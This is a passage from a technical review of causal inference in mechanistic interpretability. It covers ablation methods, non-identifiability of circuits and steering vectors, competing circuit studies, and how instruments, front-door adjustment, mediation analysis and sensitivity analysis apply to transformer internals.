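Zero ablation remains common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation as a check. Choosing between zero and mean ablation can change the size of a circuit. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a circuit needed more components to keep its performance when the other components were set to zero than when they were set to their means.

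Li and Janson's results for whole circuits are harder to interpret. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the published IOI circuit had 29% less loss. With the other methods, searches found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss. Li and Janson regard this as evidence for optimal ablation, because under it a carefully studied circuit is close to the best for its size. But this argument assumes that the published circuit is nearly right, and that circuit failed its discoverers' own completeness test.

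Optimal ablation can do little damage and still put the network in an unnatural state. Gradient descent could find a constant that the component never outputs but that happens to help on the chosen task, perhaps through a dormant pathway. Li and Janson did not constrain the constant to prevent this. Optimal ablation gives a good estimate of how well the rest of the network *could* do without the component's information, but this may be better than it does in any state it normally reaches.

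### Why some departure is unavoidable

Despite these problems, researchers need edits that put the network in an unnatural state to distinguish causes from correlations. In the three-equation network from the discussion of confounding, where A equals B on every ordinary prompt, setting A alone shows that A has no effect. An edit that preserved every natural correlation would have to change A and B together, which would again make B's effect look like A's.

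Distance from natural states doesn't separate good edits from bad ones either. In the network with c, d and t, the only natural states are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1). Patching t, which reveals the real mechanism, gives (−1, 0, 1), at a distance of 2 from both. The misleading patch gives (0, 1, −1), which is only √2 from the nearest natural state, so picking the edit with the smaller distance would mean picking the wrong one.

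Patching t breaks the correlation between t and c, but the output still depends on t in the usual way. The misleading patch, by contrast, works only because it moves d to a value the network never produces. Researchers can check for this by comparing which units are active before and after an edit, as Grant and colleagues suggest, and by repeating the edit in other contexts. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which all the information has to pass through, and checking which components normally write to them.

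"Ordinary input" also needs a definition. Two signals that always agree on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts may differ in other text, so an edit that separates them could produce a state that does not occur on IOI prompts but does occur elsewhere. Comparing the edited activations with activations from a wider range of text would test this.

Sometimes the broken correlation is itself part of the mechanism. Grant and colleagues give the example

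Y = h₁ − h₂ + ½(h₃ + h₄)

where h₁ and h₂ are equal on every natural prompt and so cancel. Patching h₂ alone from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) changes the output from 1 to −1, exactly the donor's output. Every value is natural and the result looks like a perfect confirmation, although h₁ and h₂ together contribute nothing on any ordinary prompt. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in real models. Approximate cancellation is more plausible, given how many late components in GPT-2 small oppose the answer that others support. In such cases the patch correctly measures what h₂ can do, but not what the pair does when the network runs undisturbed.

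## Different mechanisms that fit the same results

Suppose a researcher avoids every problem described so far, so that each edit changes only the intended signal, no backup mechanism responds, and no activation leaves its natural range. The results may still fit more than one account of how the network works. This problem is called non-identifiability. Two hypotheses predict the same outcome for every experiment run so far, so the results aren't evidence for one over the other.

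Confounding is one way that different mechanisms can fit the same results, as with the recordings from the three-equation network. But non-identifiability doesn't need a common cause, and it can remain when every edit is clean. Repeating the same edits on more prompts may not help, because both hypotheses may predict those results too. Telling them apart takes a different kind of edit, or an assumption that rules one out. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

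### An interaction that single edits miss

Kadu and colleagues give a simple case with two components, where A's output feeds B. They summarise each output by one number, a and b, and let the connection be linear:

b = ma + c

Take m = 2 and c = 0. On the clean prompt a is 1, so b is 2. Now compare two hypotheses about the output:

First: Y = a + b
Second: Y = a + b + ½(a − 1)(b − 2a)

| Edit | a | b | Y, first hypothesis | Y, second hypothesis |
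|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Patch B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Patching A alone makes the second bracket zero, because B recomputes to 2a, and patching B alone makes the first bracket zero, because A stays at 1. Patching one site at a time therefore cannot distinguish the hypotheses, whatever values are used. But the hypotheses differ on B's effect once A has changed. With A at 3, raising b from 2 to 5 raises Y by 3 under the first hypothesis and by 6 under the second.

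In general, if a₀ is A's clean value, anyone can add a multiple of

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

to any hypothesis without changing what it predicts for single-site patching. Kadu and colleagues call the set of all such undetectable differences the blind space. Statisticians who design experiments know the problem as aliasing. Patching adds a complication, because the experimenter chooses the value of A but the network determines where B lands.

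The blind space grows quickly with the number of components. Suppose the candidate hypotheses are all polynomials of degree 3 or less. With two components, such a polynomial has ten coefficients. Single-site patching measures the output only along two straight lines that cross at the clean state. A cubic has four coefficients along each line, and the lines share one point, so the experiment fixes seven quantities and leaves three, or 30%, free. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and five lines, which fix 16 quantities and leave 40, or 71.4%, free.

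Holding B at its clean value while patching A would reveal the difference in the table, but it would miss the product (a − a₀)(b − b₀), where b₀ is B's clean value, because that product is zero whenever either component is at its clean value. Which terms can go undetected also depends on how A reaches B. If A acts through an idealised normalisation step, only terms of degree 5 or higher can go undetected, and if it acts through a softmax or a gate, no polynomial term can.

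Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs in the trained networks GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention layers. In every run, B's recomputed values scattered around the fitted line instead of falling exactly on it. Single-site patching could therefore separate any two cubic hypotheses in principle, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 runs, the hidden term's mean square was more than ten times larger when they patched both sites together than when they patched one at a time. Some randomly chosen terms also had ratios close to ten, so they compared the hidden term with 200 random ones from the same run. Its ratio exceeded 95% of theirs in 180 runs.

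They chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and the runs share prompts and tasks. The ratios also measure only how visible such an interaction would be. To test whether a network has one, they patch both heads at once in the IOI circuit.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Polynomials are an abstract stand-in for rival mechanisms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted actual circuits and algorithms in networks small enough to check very large numbers of candidates. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

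They first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. Then they tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Each circuit allowed 535.8 consistent labellings on average, for a total of 45,543 across all 85.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that might carry its intermediate values. To test a candidate location, they copied those neurons' activations from one input to another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 alignments with perfect accuracy, including some for each.

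As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates, presumably because it left less spare capacity for each task.

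Some of these explanations conflict more than others. Two circuits that pass contradict each other only if each is claimed to be how the intact network computes XOR, and further edits could rule out many of these circuits. The alignments are harder to dismiss because each already predicted the result of every swap in its test. Several alignments with the same algorithm might not conflict, since they could be redundant copies of it. The conflict is clearest when a network aligns perfectly with two different algorithms.

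Toy networks like these probably have far more spare capacity for their task than a language model does. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might shrink at scale, but argue that someone would have to show this. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

### What a flexible mapping can fit

The alignments in the XOR network assigned algorithm variables to groups of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed the mapping to be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They prove that every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network, on five assumptions:

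- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values some input would produce. It depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If the activations still determine the whole input, a flexible enough mapping can compute the algorithm's output after any swap, then set an activation that makes the network produce that output. The success comes from the mapping, so the network could be doing something quite different from the algorithm.

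Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings, on Pythia language models and the IOI task. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. The mappings reached 100% accuracy even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions helps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear alignment was nearly perfect only after full training, and rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Testing on new material also helps. The non-linear mapping failed when the test prompts used names that weren't in the training prompts. But restricting the mapping to linear functions assumes that networks encode information linearly, and some concepts don't appear to be encoded that way. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the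 task.

Linear methods can have a uniqueness problem of their own. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in one layer into a change in the logits. If v₀ is in the null space of J, then

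J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v and v + v₀ steer the model equally well.

The proof assumes that the prompts are varied, that the logits respond smoothly and almost linearly, that steering has some effect, and that J has a null space. It also assumes that researchers work at a single layer and judge vectors by the output. Since J differs between prompts, the two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if v₀ is in J's null space for all of them, which is a stronger condition than J having a null space on each prompt.

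The experiments don't test this condition directly, because Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors at right angles to v, and such vectors needn't be in the null space. Across five traits, the change in behaviour averaged 0.119 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.131 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector probably has little overlap with the directions that affect a given trait, so a small change is unsurprising. With 50 random vectors per trait, the average exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

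For sentiment in Llama, vectors from two extraction methods pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54) but produced similar scores. Quite different vectors may have the same effect, or neither may have had much effect. The algebra is sound under its assumptions, but the experiments provide less evidence about how large the problem is.

### Small groups of neurons that each flip an answer

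In a second study, Yavuz looked for alternative mechanisms inside pretrained language models. The study follows a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change, and whether removing a different set would have the same effect.

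The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their values with those recorded when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In this example, the answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred the first token of "Simba" to that of "Scar". Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group.

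| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest set that flips: median (range) | Two disjoint sets each flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 4 (1–6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 2 (1–8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 2 (1–7) | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, the smallest sufficient sets had 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models. In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, two sets with no neuron in common were each sufficient.

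Disjoint sets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results. The same pattern would also appear if the neurons' effects simply added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 2.5, any three neurons flip the answer, so the group contains four separate sets that do. If the lead is 6.5, a flip takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. The neurons work in the same way in both cases. The measured effects were close to additive, since a scaled sum of single-neuron effects typically explained 84–90% of the variance across subsets.

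Two disjoint sufficient sets can therefore be two halves of one distributed signal, either of which is enough to cross a threshold, rather than two mechanisms. This isn't overdetermination, because the sets flip the answer only when someone patches them. Patching in values from unrelated two-step questions also reduced the lead by a median of 85–92%, so some of the effect was disruption. The counts apply only to the 12 neurons Yavuz chose and to edits at the last token. Yavuz identified the disjoint sets from the logits, without checking the text the models would generate.

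### One mechanism or many

Two 2026 studies of whole circuits reach opposite conclusions from the same kind of result. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model has no unique mechanism for a task. The team searched GPT-2 for subgraphs that perform indirect object identification (IOI) with every other connection set to zero, and penalised each search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the resulting subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both ranked the right name above the wrong one on 100% of prompts. They had 96 connections in common, or 4.1% of their combined total. Twenty such subgraphs had only 11 connections in common, out of a combined total of 7,382.

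When Chen and colleagues removed the first subgraph from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though the remaining network still contained 93% of the second subgraph's connections. Either the few connections the two subgraphs share matter a great deal, or the second subgraph works only when the rest of the network is off. This casts doubt on their claim that neither subgraph is a dormant backup because each is already active in normal operation.

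One of their smallest subgraphs points to the second possibility. It has three connections, running from the input through the first MLP to head 10.7 and on to the output, and it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. But head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, which on ordinary runs lowers the logit of the right name. Without its usual inputs, the head probably attends equally to every position. Because "John" occurs twice in the prompt, the head would then lower the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary", giving the right answer through a mechanism that the intact GPT-2 doesn't use.

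Some of the variety among circuits also comes from a weak criterion for success. With another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to get the task right with circuits that had to match the model's full output distribution. The least similar pair shared 6.4% of its connections under the first criterion and 34% under the second.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that circuits can look different while describing the same computation. They studied a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They used words from four frequency bands, plus a mixture of all four, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Pairs of circuits shared between 37% and 79% of their connections on average, depending on the model. That could suggest that models handle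 rare and common words differently, but several tests pointed the other way:

- In the largest model, two searches on the same band shared 38.5% of their connections, hardly more than searches on different bands (36.6%).
- Connections found for only one band improved performance on the others 81–97% as much as on their own.
- In all but the smallest model, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

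Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their tests did detect that difference. This makes the negative result more convincing, though it covers connections between components and not individual token positions or features. Their study is the stronger evidence about normal operation because they tested whether circuits could replace each other as well as whether they overlapped.

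The tiny intersection of Chen and colleagues' twenty subgraphs is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each search independently had a 90% chance of including an important connection, the chance of finding it in all twenty would be only 12%. Counting the connections that appear in most searches, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, avoids this problem. But Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for differences, so their result shows how much two passing circuits can differ, which repeating an ordinary search would not.

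Both studies agree that one discovered circuit shouldn't be called *the* mechanism. Whether this undermines a claim depends on how detailed the claim is. "The model copies the token that followed last time" can be true of every circuit found for the copying task, but "the signal travels along these 400 connections and no others" can't be true of them all. Méloux and colleagues note a similar case in physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, so someone who only needs predictions can use either.

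The comparison fails when rival circuits would respond differently to an edit that nobody has tried. Kadu and colleagues' two formulas agree on every single-site patch, but changing both components would give 8 under one formula and 7 under the other. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) offers a decomposition that gives each patching method a unique representative, but only for first-order effects, and these formulas differ by a product of two changes, which is a second-order effect. Engineers can usually distinguish between such circuits by making the joint edit in the network, which they couldn't do with a historical record. However, no such experiment can determine which concept a flexible mapping has found unless researchers first restrict the mapping.

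## Adjustment, instruments and sensitivity analysis

Economists and epidemiologists often can't run the experiment that would settle a causal question, so they have developed methods for estimating effects when there may be a hidden common cause. Each method relies on assumptions in place of the experiment. In a neural network, the architecture often makes these assumptions clearly true or false.

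### Randomisation

The statistician Ronald Fisher made the classic case for randomised experiments in *The Design of Experiments* (1935). If chance alone decides who gets a treatment, the treatment can't share a cause with the outcome, even one nobody has thought of. The simplest version of the argument also assumes that people take the treatment they are assigned and that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome.

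Patching already meets these conditions. The component always takes the value the experimenter gives it, separate runs don't affect each other, and each prompt serves as its own control. Random assignment would therefore add nothing to a comparison on a single prompt.

Randomisation is still useful for choosing prompts and donors. If a researcher picks the names and their order independently at random for each donor, the name and position signals will be uncorrelated across donors, and a regression on both can estimate their separate effects. This doesn't work for signals that change together in every available donor.

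### Back-door adjustment

Pearl set out two criteria for estimating effects from recorded data in *Causal Diagrams for Empirical Research* (1995). The back-door criterion concerns paths from A to Y that begin with an arrow into A, such as A ← U → B → Y. A set of variables S meets the criterion if it blocks every such path and includes no consequences of A. Researchers can then compare cases with the same S and average the results:

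P(y | do(a)) = Σₛ P(y | a, s) P(s)

As *A Neural Mean Embedding Approach for Back-door and Front-door Adjustment* (2022) explains, the adjustment set S can omit the hidden cause if it includes a variable that blocks the hidden cause's path to the treatment.

For an attention head, the residual stream just before it, at every token position, is an ideal choice for the adjustment set S. The head computes its output only from the stream, so a common cause can affect the head only through the stream. Researchers can also record the stream completely.

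But the formula also requires overlap, or positivity, which means that every value of A must be possible at every value of S. A head produces exactly one output for a given stream, so overlap fails completely. If researchers adjust for only a few dozen features instead, A varies again, but its remaining variation comes from parts of the stream that other components may also read, which brings back omitted-variable bias. Patching solves the problem by changing the head's output while keeping the stream the same, a combination that never occurs naturally.

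### The front-door criterion

The front-door criterion is for cases where nobody can measure the common cause of X and Y but researchers can measure a mediator M between them. Pearl's standard example is smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, where a hidden gene might affect both smoking and cancer. The formula combines the effect of X on M with the effect of M on Y:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

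*Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators* (2021) states the assumptions formally. M must carry the whole effect of X on Y, and no hidden cause may affect both X and M, or both M and Y once X is fixed.

In the two-layer network from the discussion of path patching, the running sum s = x + f₀(x) can serve as M. The network's output is s + f₁(s), where f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares it. Changing x from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 12 to 0. Replacing s with its value for x = 0 has the same effect, because the output depends on x only through s. Replacing only f₀'s output with its value for x = 0 lowers the network's output by 10, so f₀'s output can't serve as M, because x also reaches the sum directly.

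In a transformer, s corresponds to the residual stream at all token positions, because attention heads in later layers can copy information from any earlier position. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that researchers must take the stream after a layer has added its output, and that the last token alone is enough only at the last layer. In GPT-2 small, a full cut for a 15-token prompt contains 15 × 768 = 11,520 numbers.

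Let X be one property of the prompt, such as its sentiment:

| Assumption | One attention head as M | The whole residual stream as M |
|---|---|---|
| M carries the whole effect of X | No, the skip connection goes around it | Yes |
| Nothing hidden affects both X and M | Depends on the prompts | Depends on the prompts |
| Nothing hidden affects both M and Y, given X | No, the rest of the prompt reaches Y by other routes | Yes |

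The condition in the middle row fails if positive prompts tend to cover different topics than negative ones. Researchers can avoid this by varying sentiment independently of topic, but then they could measure the effect of sentiment by comparing outputs, without the front-door formula. Overlap is a problem here too, because researchers can usually identify the prompt from the full stream.

The full cut is also uninformative about circuits. If a researcher replaces the whole stream at any layer with that of a donor prompt of the same length, the model produces the donor's output, whatever the behaviour under study. *CausalGym* (2024) uses the bottleneck for a more limited argument: if a feature of the input influences the output, every layer must carry it at some token position, so a search of any layer should find it, although a search of a particular head might not.

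Published uses of the front-door criterion with language models mostly concern prompts and answers. *Causal Prompting* (2024) treats the model's written reasoning as the mediator and ignores possible confounders of that reasoning so that the causal graph fits the criterion. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a conditional version of the criterion for factual questions. *Causality is all you need* (2023) builds the adjustment into the layers of a new network but doesn't use it to test a circuit in an existing one.

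### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a source of variation in A that affects Y only through A. In *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (1996), Angrist, Imbens and Rubin used the US draft lottery to study how military service affected later mortality. The lottery assigned numbers at random, and men with low numbers were more likely to serve.

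A valid instrument Z must change A (relevance), affect Y only through A (exclusion), and share no causes with Y (independence). The effect of A must also be the same for everyone, or Z must never push A in opposite directions for different people. The instrumental estimate is

(change in Y when Z changes) / (change in A when Z changes)

Suppose a researcher uses a change to one word of the prompt as the instrument for a head's output A. The change raises A by 0.2, which is called the first stage, and each unit of A raises Y by 0.5. The path through A therefore raises Y by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. But the new word also raises Y by 0.3 through paths that go around the head. Y rises by 0.4 in total, so the estimate is

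0.4 / 0.2 = 0.5 + 0.3/0.2 = 2.0

The estimate of 2 is four times the true effect of 0.5, and using more prompts would make it more precise without reducing the bias. The bias is the leak divided by the first stage, so with a first stage of 1, the same leak would give an estimate of 0.8. If the researcher instead raised A by 0.2 directly and left everything else unchanged, Y would rise by 0.1, giving the correct effect of 0.5.

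Violations of exclusion like this one are normal in a transformer. Changing a word alters the residual stream, which the head reads, but the skip connection carries the same change to every later component. Editing an earlier head has the same problem, because that head also writes to the residual stream. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues note, the architecture guarantees a route around any activation a researcher patches. Exclusion is guaranteed only if the edit changes just the component's own input, and a researcher who can do that can also set the component's output directly.

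Studies that use instruments inside transformers are rare. *OrthoFormer* (Luo, 2026) builds them into a new architecture for sequences in which each hidden state depends on the previous one. A hidden confounder, which persists from step to step with weight ρ, also affects the states. The instrument is the state from k steps earlier. It isn't fully valid because it still correlates with the confounder, but that correlation shrinks in proportion to ρᵏ.

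Luo concludes that the bias of the estimate shrinks at the same rate. However, the bias is the leak divided by the first stage, which also weakens as the lag k grows. If the confounder persists more strongly than the state (ρ > w), the bias doesn't shrink to zero. For example, suppose w is 0.5, ρ is 0.8, the confounder has a weight of 1, and the noise in both equations has variance 1. Ordinary regression then gives an estimate of about 0.87 for w, an instrument from two steps back gives 0.84, and longer lags approach 0.8. Luo's experiments use only synthetic data, and they estimate parameters of the process that generated the sequences, not the effects of components in a trained language model.

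### Instruments in the brain

Neuroscientists have a better reason to use instruments, because they can't set every neuron's activity. With optogenetics, they make neurons sensitive to light and activate them with a laser, but the light usually reaches many neurons at once. In *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) simulated three neurons, A, B and C. Light activated both A and B, but only B drove C, and ordinary regression wrongly found a connection from A to C.

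The light can't serve as an instrument for A's effect on C, because it also activates B, which affects C. A changed word in a prompt has the same problem. Lepperød and colleagues instead used the refractory period, the few milliseconds after a spike when a neuron can't fire again. If A has just fired, the light can't activate it but can still activate B. Whether A is refractory when the light comes on is close to random, so they compared C's response on trials where A could fire with trials where it couldn't.

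The timing of spikes also depends partly on the state of the whole network, which biases the estimate. Subtracting C's activity just before the response, a technique called difference in differences, was meant to reduce this bias. The combined method correctly estimated the effect of A on C as near zero. But in larger simulated networks it needed about a million trials to converge, and it did worse as the light reached more neurons.

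Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose using randomly varying lasers as instruments in the fly brain. In their simulation of two unconnected neurons with a common input, regression found a positive effect no matter how much data it used, while the instrumental estimate converged to zero. Because a fly has about 10¹⁰ possible pairs of neurons, they used the known wiring to start from the assumption that neurons with no synapse between them have little or no direct effect on each other. This assumption greatly reduced the data needed in simulations, and enough data can overturn it. They note that stimulating every neuron independently while recording all of them would identify the whole system in one experiment, but optical limits make this impractical. In a transformer, the equivalent intervention on one component takes one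 extra run per prompt.

### Sequential ignorability

Mediation analysis also relies on an assumption about hidden causes. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, illustrate it with an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The original researchers thought the public-order report reduced tolerance for the rally by making students care more about public order.

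Imai and colleagues prove that recorded data identify the average mediated effect under sequential ignorability, which has two parts:

- The treatment is as good as random, given what researchers know about people beforehand.
- Among people with the same treatment and the same background, the mediator is also as good as random, and every value of it is possible.

Random assignment of the reports guarantees the first part but not the second, because a student's politics may affect both concern for public order and tolerance for the Klan. If the treatment has changed a common cause, adjusting for that cause doesn't solve the problem without further assumptions.

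In a network, the first part holds by design if a researcher runs every prompt in both its clean and corrupted versions. The second part generally fails across different prompts, because the rest of the text affects both the head and the bypass. It holds trivially within a single prompt, because the head has only one value and a constant is independent of everything. But having only one value again violates overlap, so recordings alone don't identify the mediated effect.

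Imai and colleagues need the second part to estimate Y(a, M(a′)). Patching makes it unnecessary in a network, because the output of a patched run is Y(a, M(a′)). *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls the independence assumptions behind such quantities controversial and presents alternatives that avoid them.

Imai and colleagues also assume that a mediator's value affects the outcome in the same way whether it arose naturally or someone set it. This is exactly true for a full activation vector, because later layers receive the same numbers either way. It may be false for a concept such as "concern for public order", because many different vectors could fit the label. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) edits a model's weights and records two possible mediators, the spread of attention and the share going to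 relevant words. It does not attribute a percentage of the effect to either, because neither was randomised. Setting the spread directly would be similarly ambiguous, because many attention patterns have the same spread.

The concept network in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* satisfies the independence condition by construction, provided that any noise in its final stage is independent of everything earlier. Overlap is still an assumption. Meeting the independence condition also doesn't make the concept labels accurate. A placebo concept added to an aircraft controller carried 98% of the measured effect, and training designed to align concepts with their effects reduced this to a still large 28%.

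### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect should be zero, so any apparent effect is a sign of bias. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen set out the method for epidemiology in *Negative Controls* (2010). In one of their examples, older people vaccinated against flu had better outcomes than unvaccinated people even before the flu season began, when the vaccine could hardly have helped, which suggests that they were healthier to begin with. The method assumes that the control is subject to the same bias as the main comparison and that its true effect is zero.

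In transformers, this second assumption is certain to hold for some outcomes. As McGrath and colleagues note, an activation at a later token can't affect activations at earlier tokens in an ordinary language model. Suppose an SAE feature at token 20 correlates with the model's prediction at token 25. A researcher could check whether the feature correlates equally well with the prediction at token 10, which it can't have influenced. A strong correlation with that earlier prediction must come from something else, most likely the shared text. A weak correlation would be less informative, because the two predictions may depend on the text in different ways.

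This check is useful for recordings but not for ablations, because ablating the feature at token 20 will always leave token 10 unchanged unless the code has a bug. For interventions, researchers compare the chosen components with ones they expect to have no effect. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) treats the selection of features from recordings as observational, and calls a feature set specific only if matched random or excluded features don't have the same effect. Such a control detects only problems it shares with the main experiment. Yavuz's random-neuron control passed because those neurons lacked the large constant activations that explained the main result.

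### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. In the Klan experiment, Imai and colleagues measured this by ρ, the correlation between the unexplained parts of the mediator and the outcome. The data are compatible with any ρ between −1 and 1. Assuming that ρ is 0, they estimated a mediated effect of −0.51 on a seven-point scale, and the estimate stays negative unless ρ is below −0.68. A conservative student would probably care more about order and be more tolerant of the Klan, which would make ρ positive, so politics is unlikely to explain the result.

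Rosenbaum's bounds, from *Sensitivity Analysis for Certain Permutation Inferences in Matched Observational Studies* (1987), apply to matched pairs. Γ is the largest factor by which a hidden cause could make the odds of treatment differ between the two members of a pair. Suppose a researcher has 20 pairs of similar prompts, where a feature is active in one prompt of each pair, and the model refuses more strongly on that prompt in 18 pairs. With no hidden cause (Γ = 1), the probability of at least 18 such pairs by chance is about 0.0002. The largest possible probability is 0.018 if Γ is 2 and 0.09 if Γ is 3.

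For risk ratios, VanderWeele and Ding introduced the E-value in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (2017):

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If a model refuses twice as often when a feature is active, the risk ratio is 2 and the E-value is 3.4. To explain the association completely, a hidden cause would need a risk ratio of at least about 3.4 with both the feature and refusal. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

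Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value, from *Making Sense of Sensitivity* (2020), applies to regression. It is the share of the remaining variance in both the treatment and the outcome that a hidden cause would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. If f² is the ratio of explained to unexplained variance for the treatment, then

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

In the earlier example of omitted-variable bias, the fitted slope was 2.3 and the true effect was 0.5. The explained variance is 2.3² = 5.29 and the unexplained variance is 2² × 0.19 = 0.76, so f² is about 7 and RV is 0.89. An RV that high would look very reassuring in most medical studies. But the omitted component B explained 81% of the variance in A and all of the remaining variance in Y, which was enough to produce nearly four fifths of the slope.

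Such strong confounders are common inside networks. Guo and colleagues found that other directions predicted about 99% of the variation in a typical feature's score, and the activations at a full cut determine the output completely. The risk ratios used in E-values can also be large. If a "golden retriever" feature fires only when "dog" is active, and "dog" is active on 1% of the prompts where "golden retriever" is inactive, the risk ratio between the two features is 100. Rosenbaum's Γ also has no safe upper limit, because the full prompt determines whether a feature is active.

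These methods are therefore more useful for showing how little a recorded correlation establishes than for defending it. The measured effect of a specified edit has no confounding for them to correct. The corresponding check for such an edit is to vary the donor prompts, the replacement values and the state of the other components.

### Does white-box access make these methods redundant?

One view is that researchers with full access to a network don't need adjustment, instruments or sensitivity analysis. McGrath and colleagues write that intervening on a network is identical to intervening in a structural causal model. Mueller and colleagues likewise treat the computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output.

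The opposing view is that access to a model's internals replaces some assumptions with others rather than removing the need for them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind a typical patching claim: the chosen components include every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate dormant pathways, and the metric captures the property of interest. They want researchers to state such assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. They say explicitly that they are not proposing to import instrumental variables.

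Their evidence that researchers neglect these assumptions is mixed. None of the 30 papers in their larger audit had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where such a section wouldn't appear. A smaller audit that included the main text also found no such section in any of its ten papers, but six of them discussed their assumptions in part. A single coder rated all ten papers.

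The two views are mostly about different estimands. The first view is right about the effect of a particular edit on particular prompts, because a patched run gives that effect exactly, while an instrument or a front-door formula would be slower and usually biased. The second view is right about the broader claims that Joshi and colleagues and Kadu and colleagues question: that a circuit is *the* mechanism, or that a component's measured effect stays the same when another component changes.

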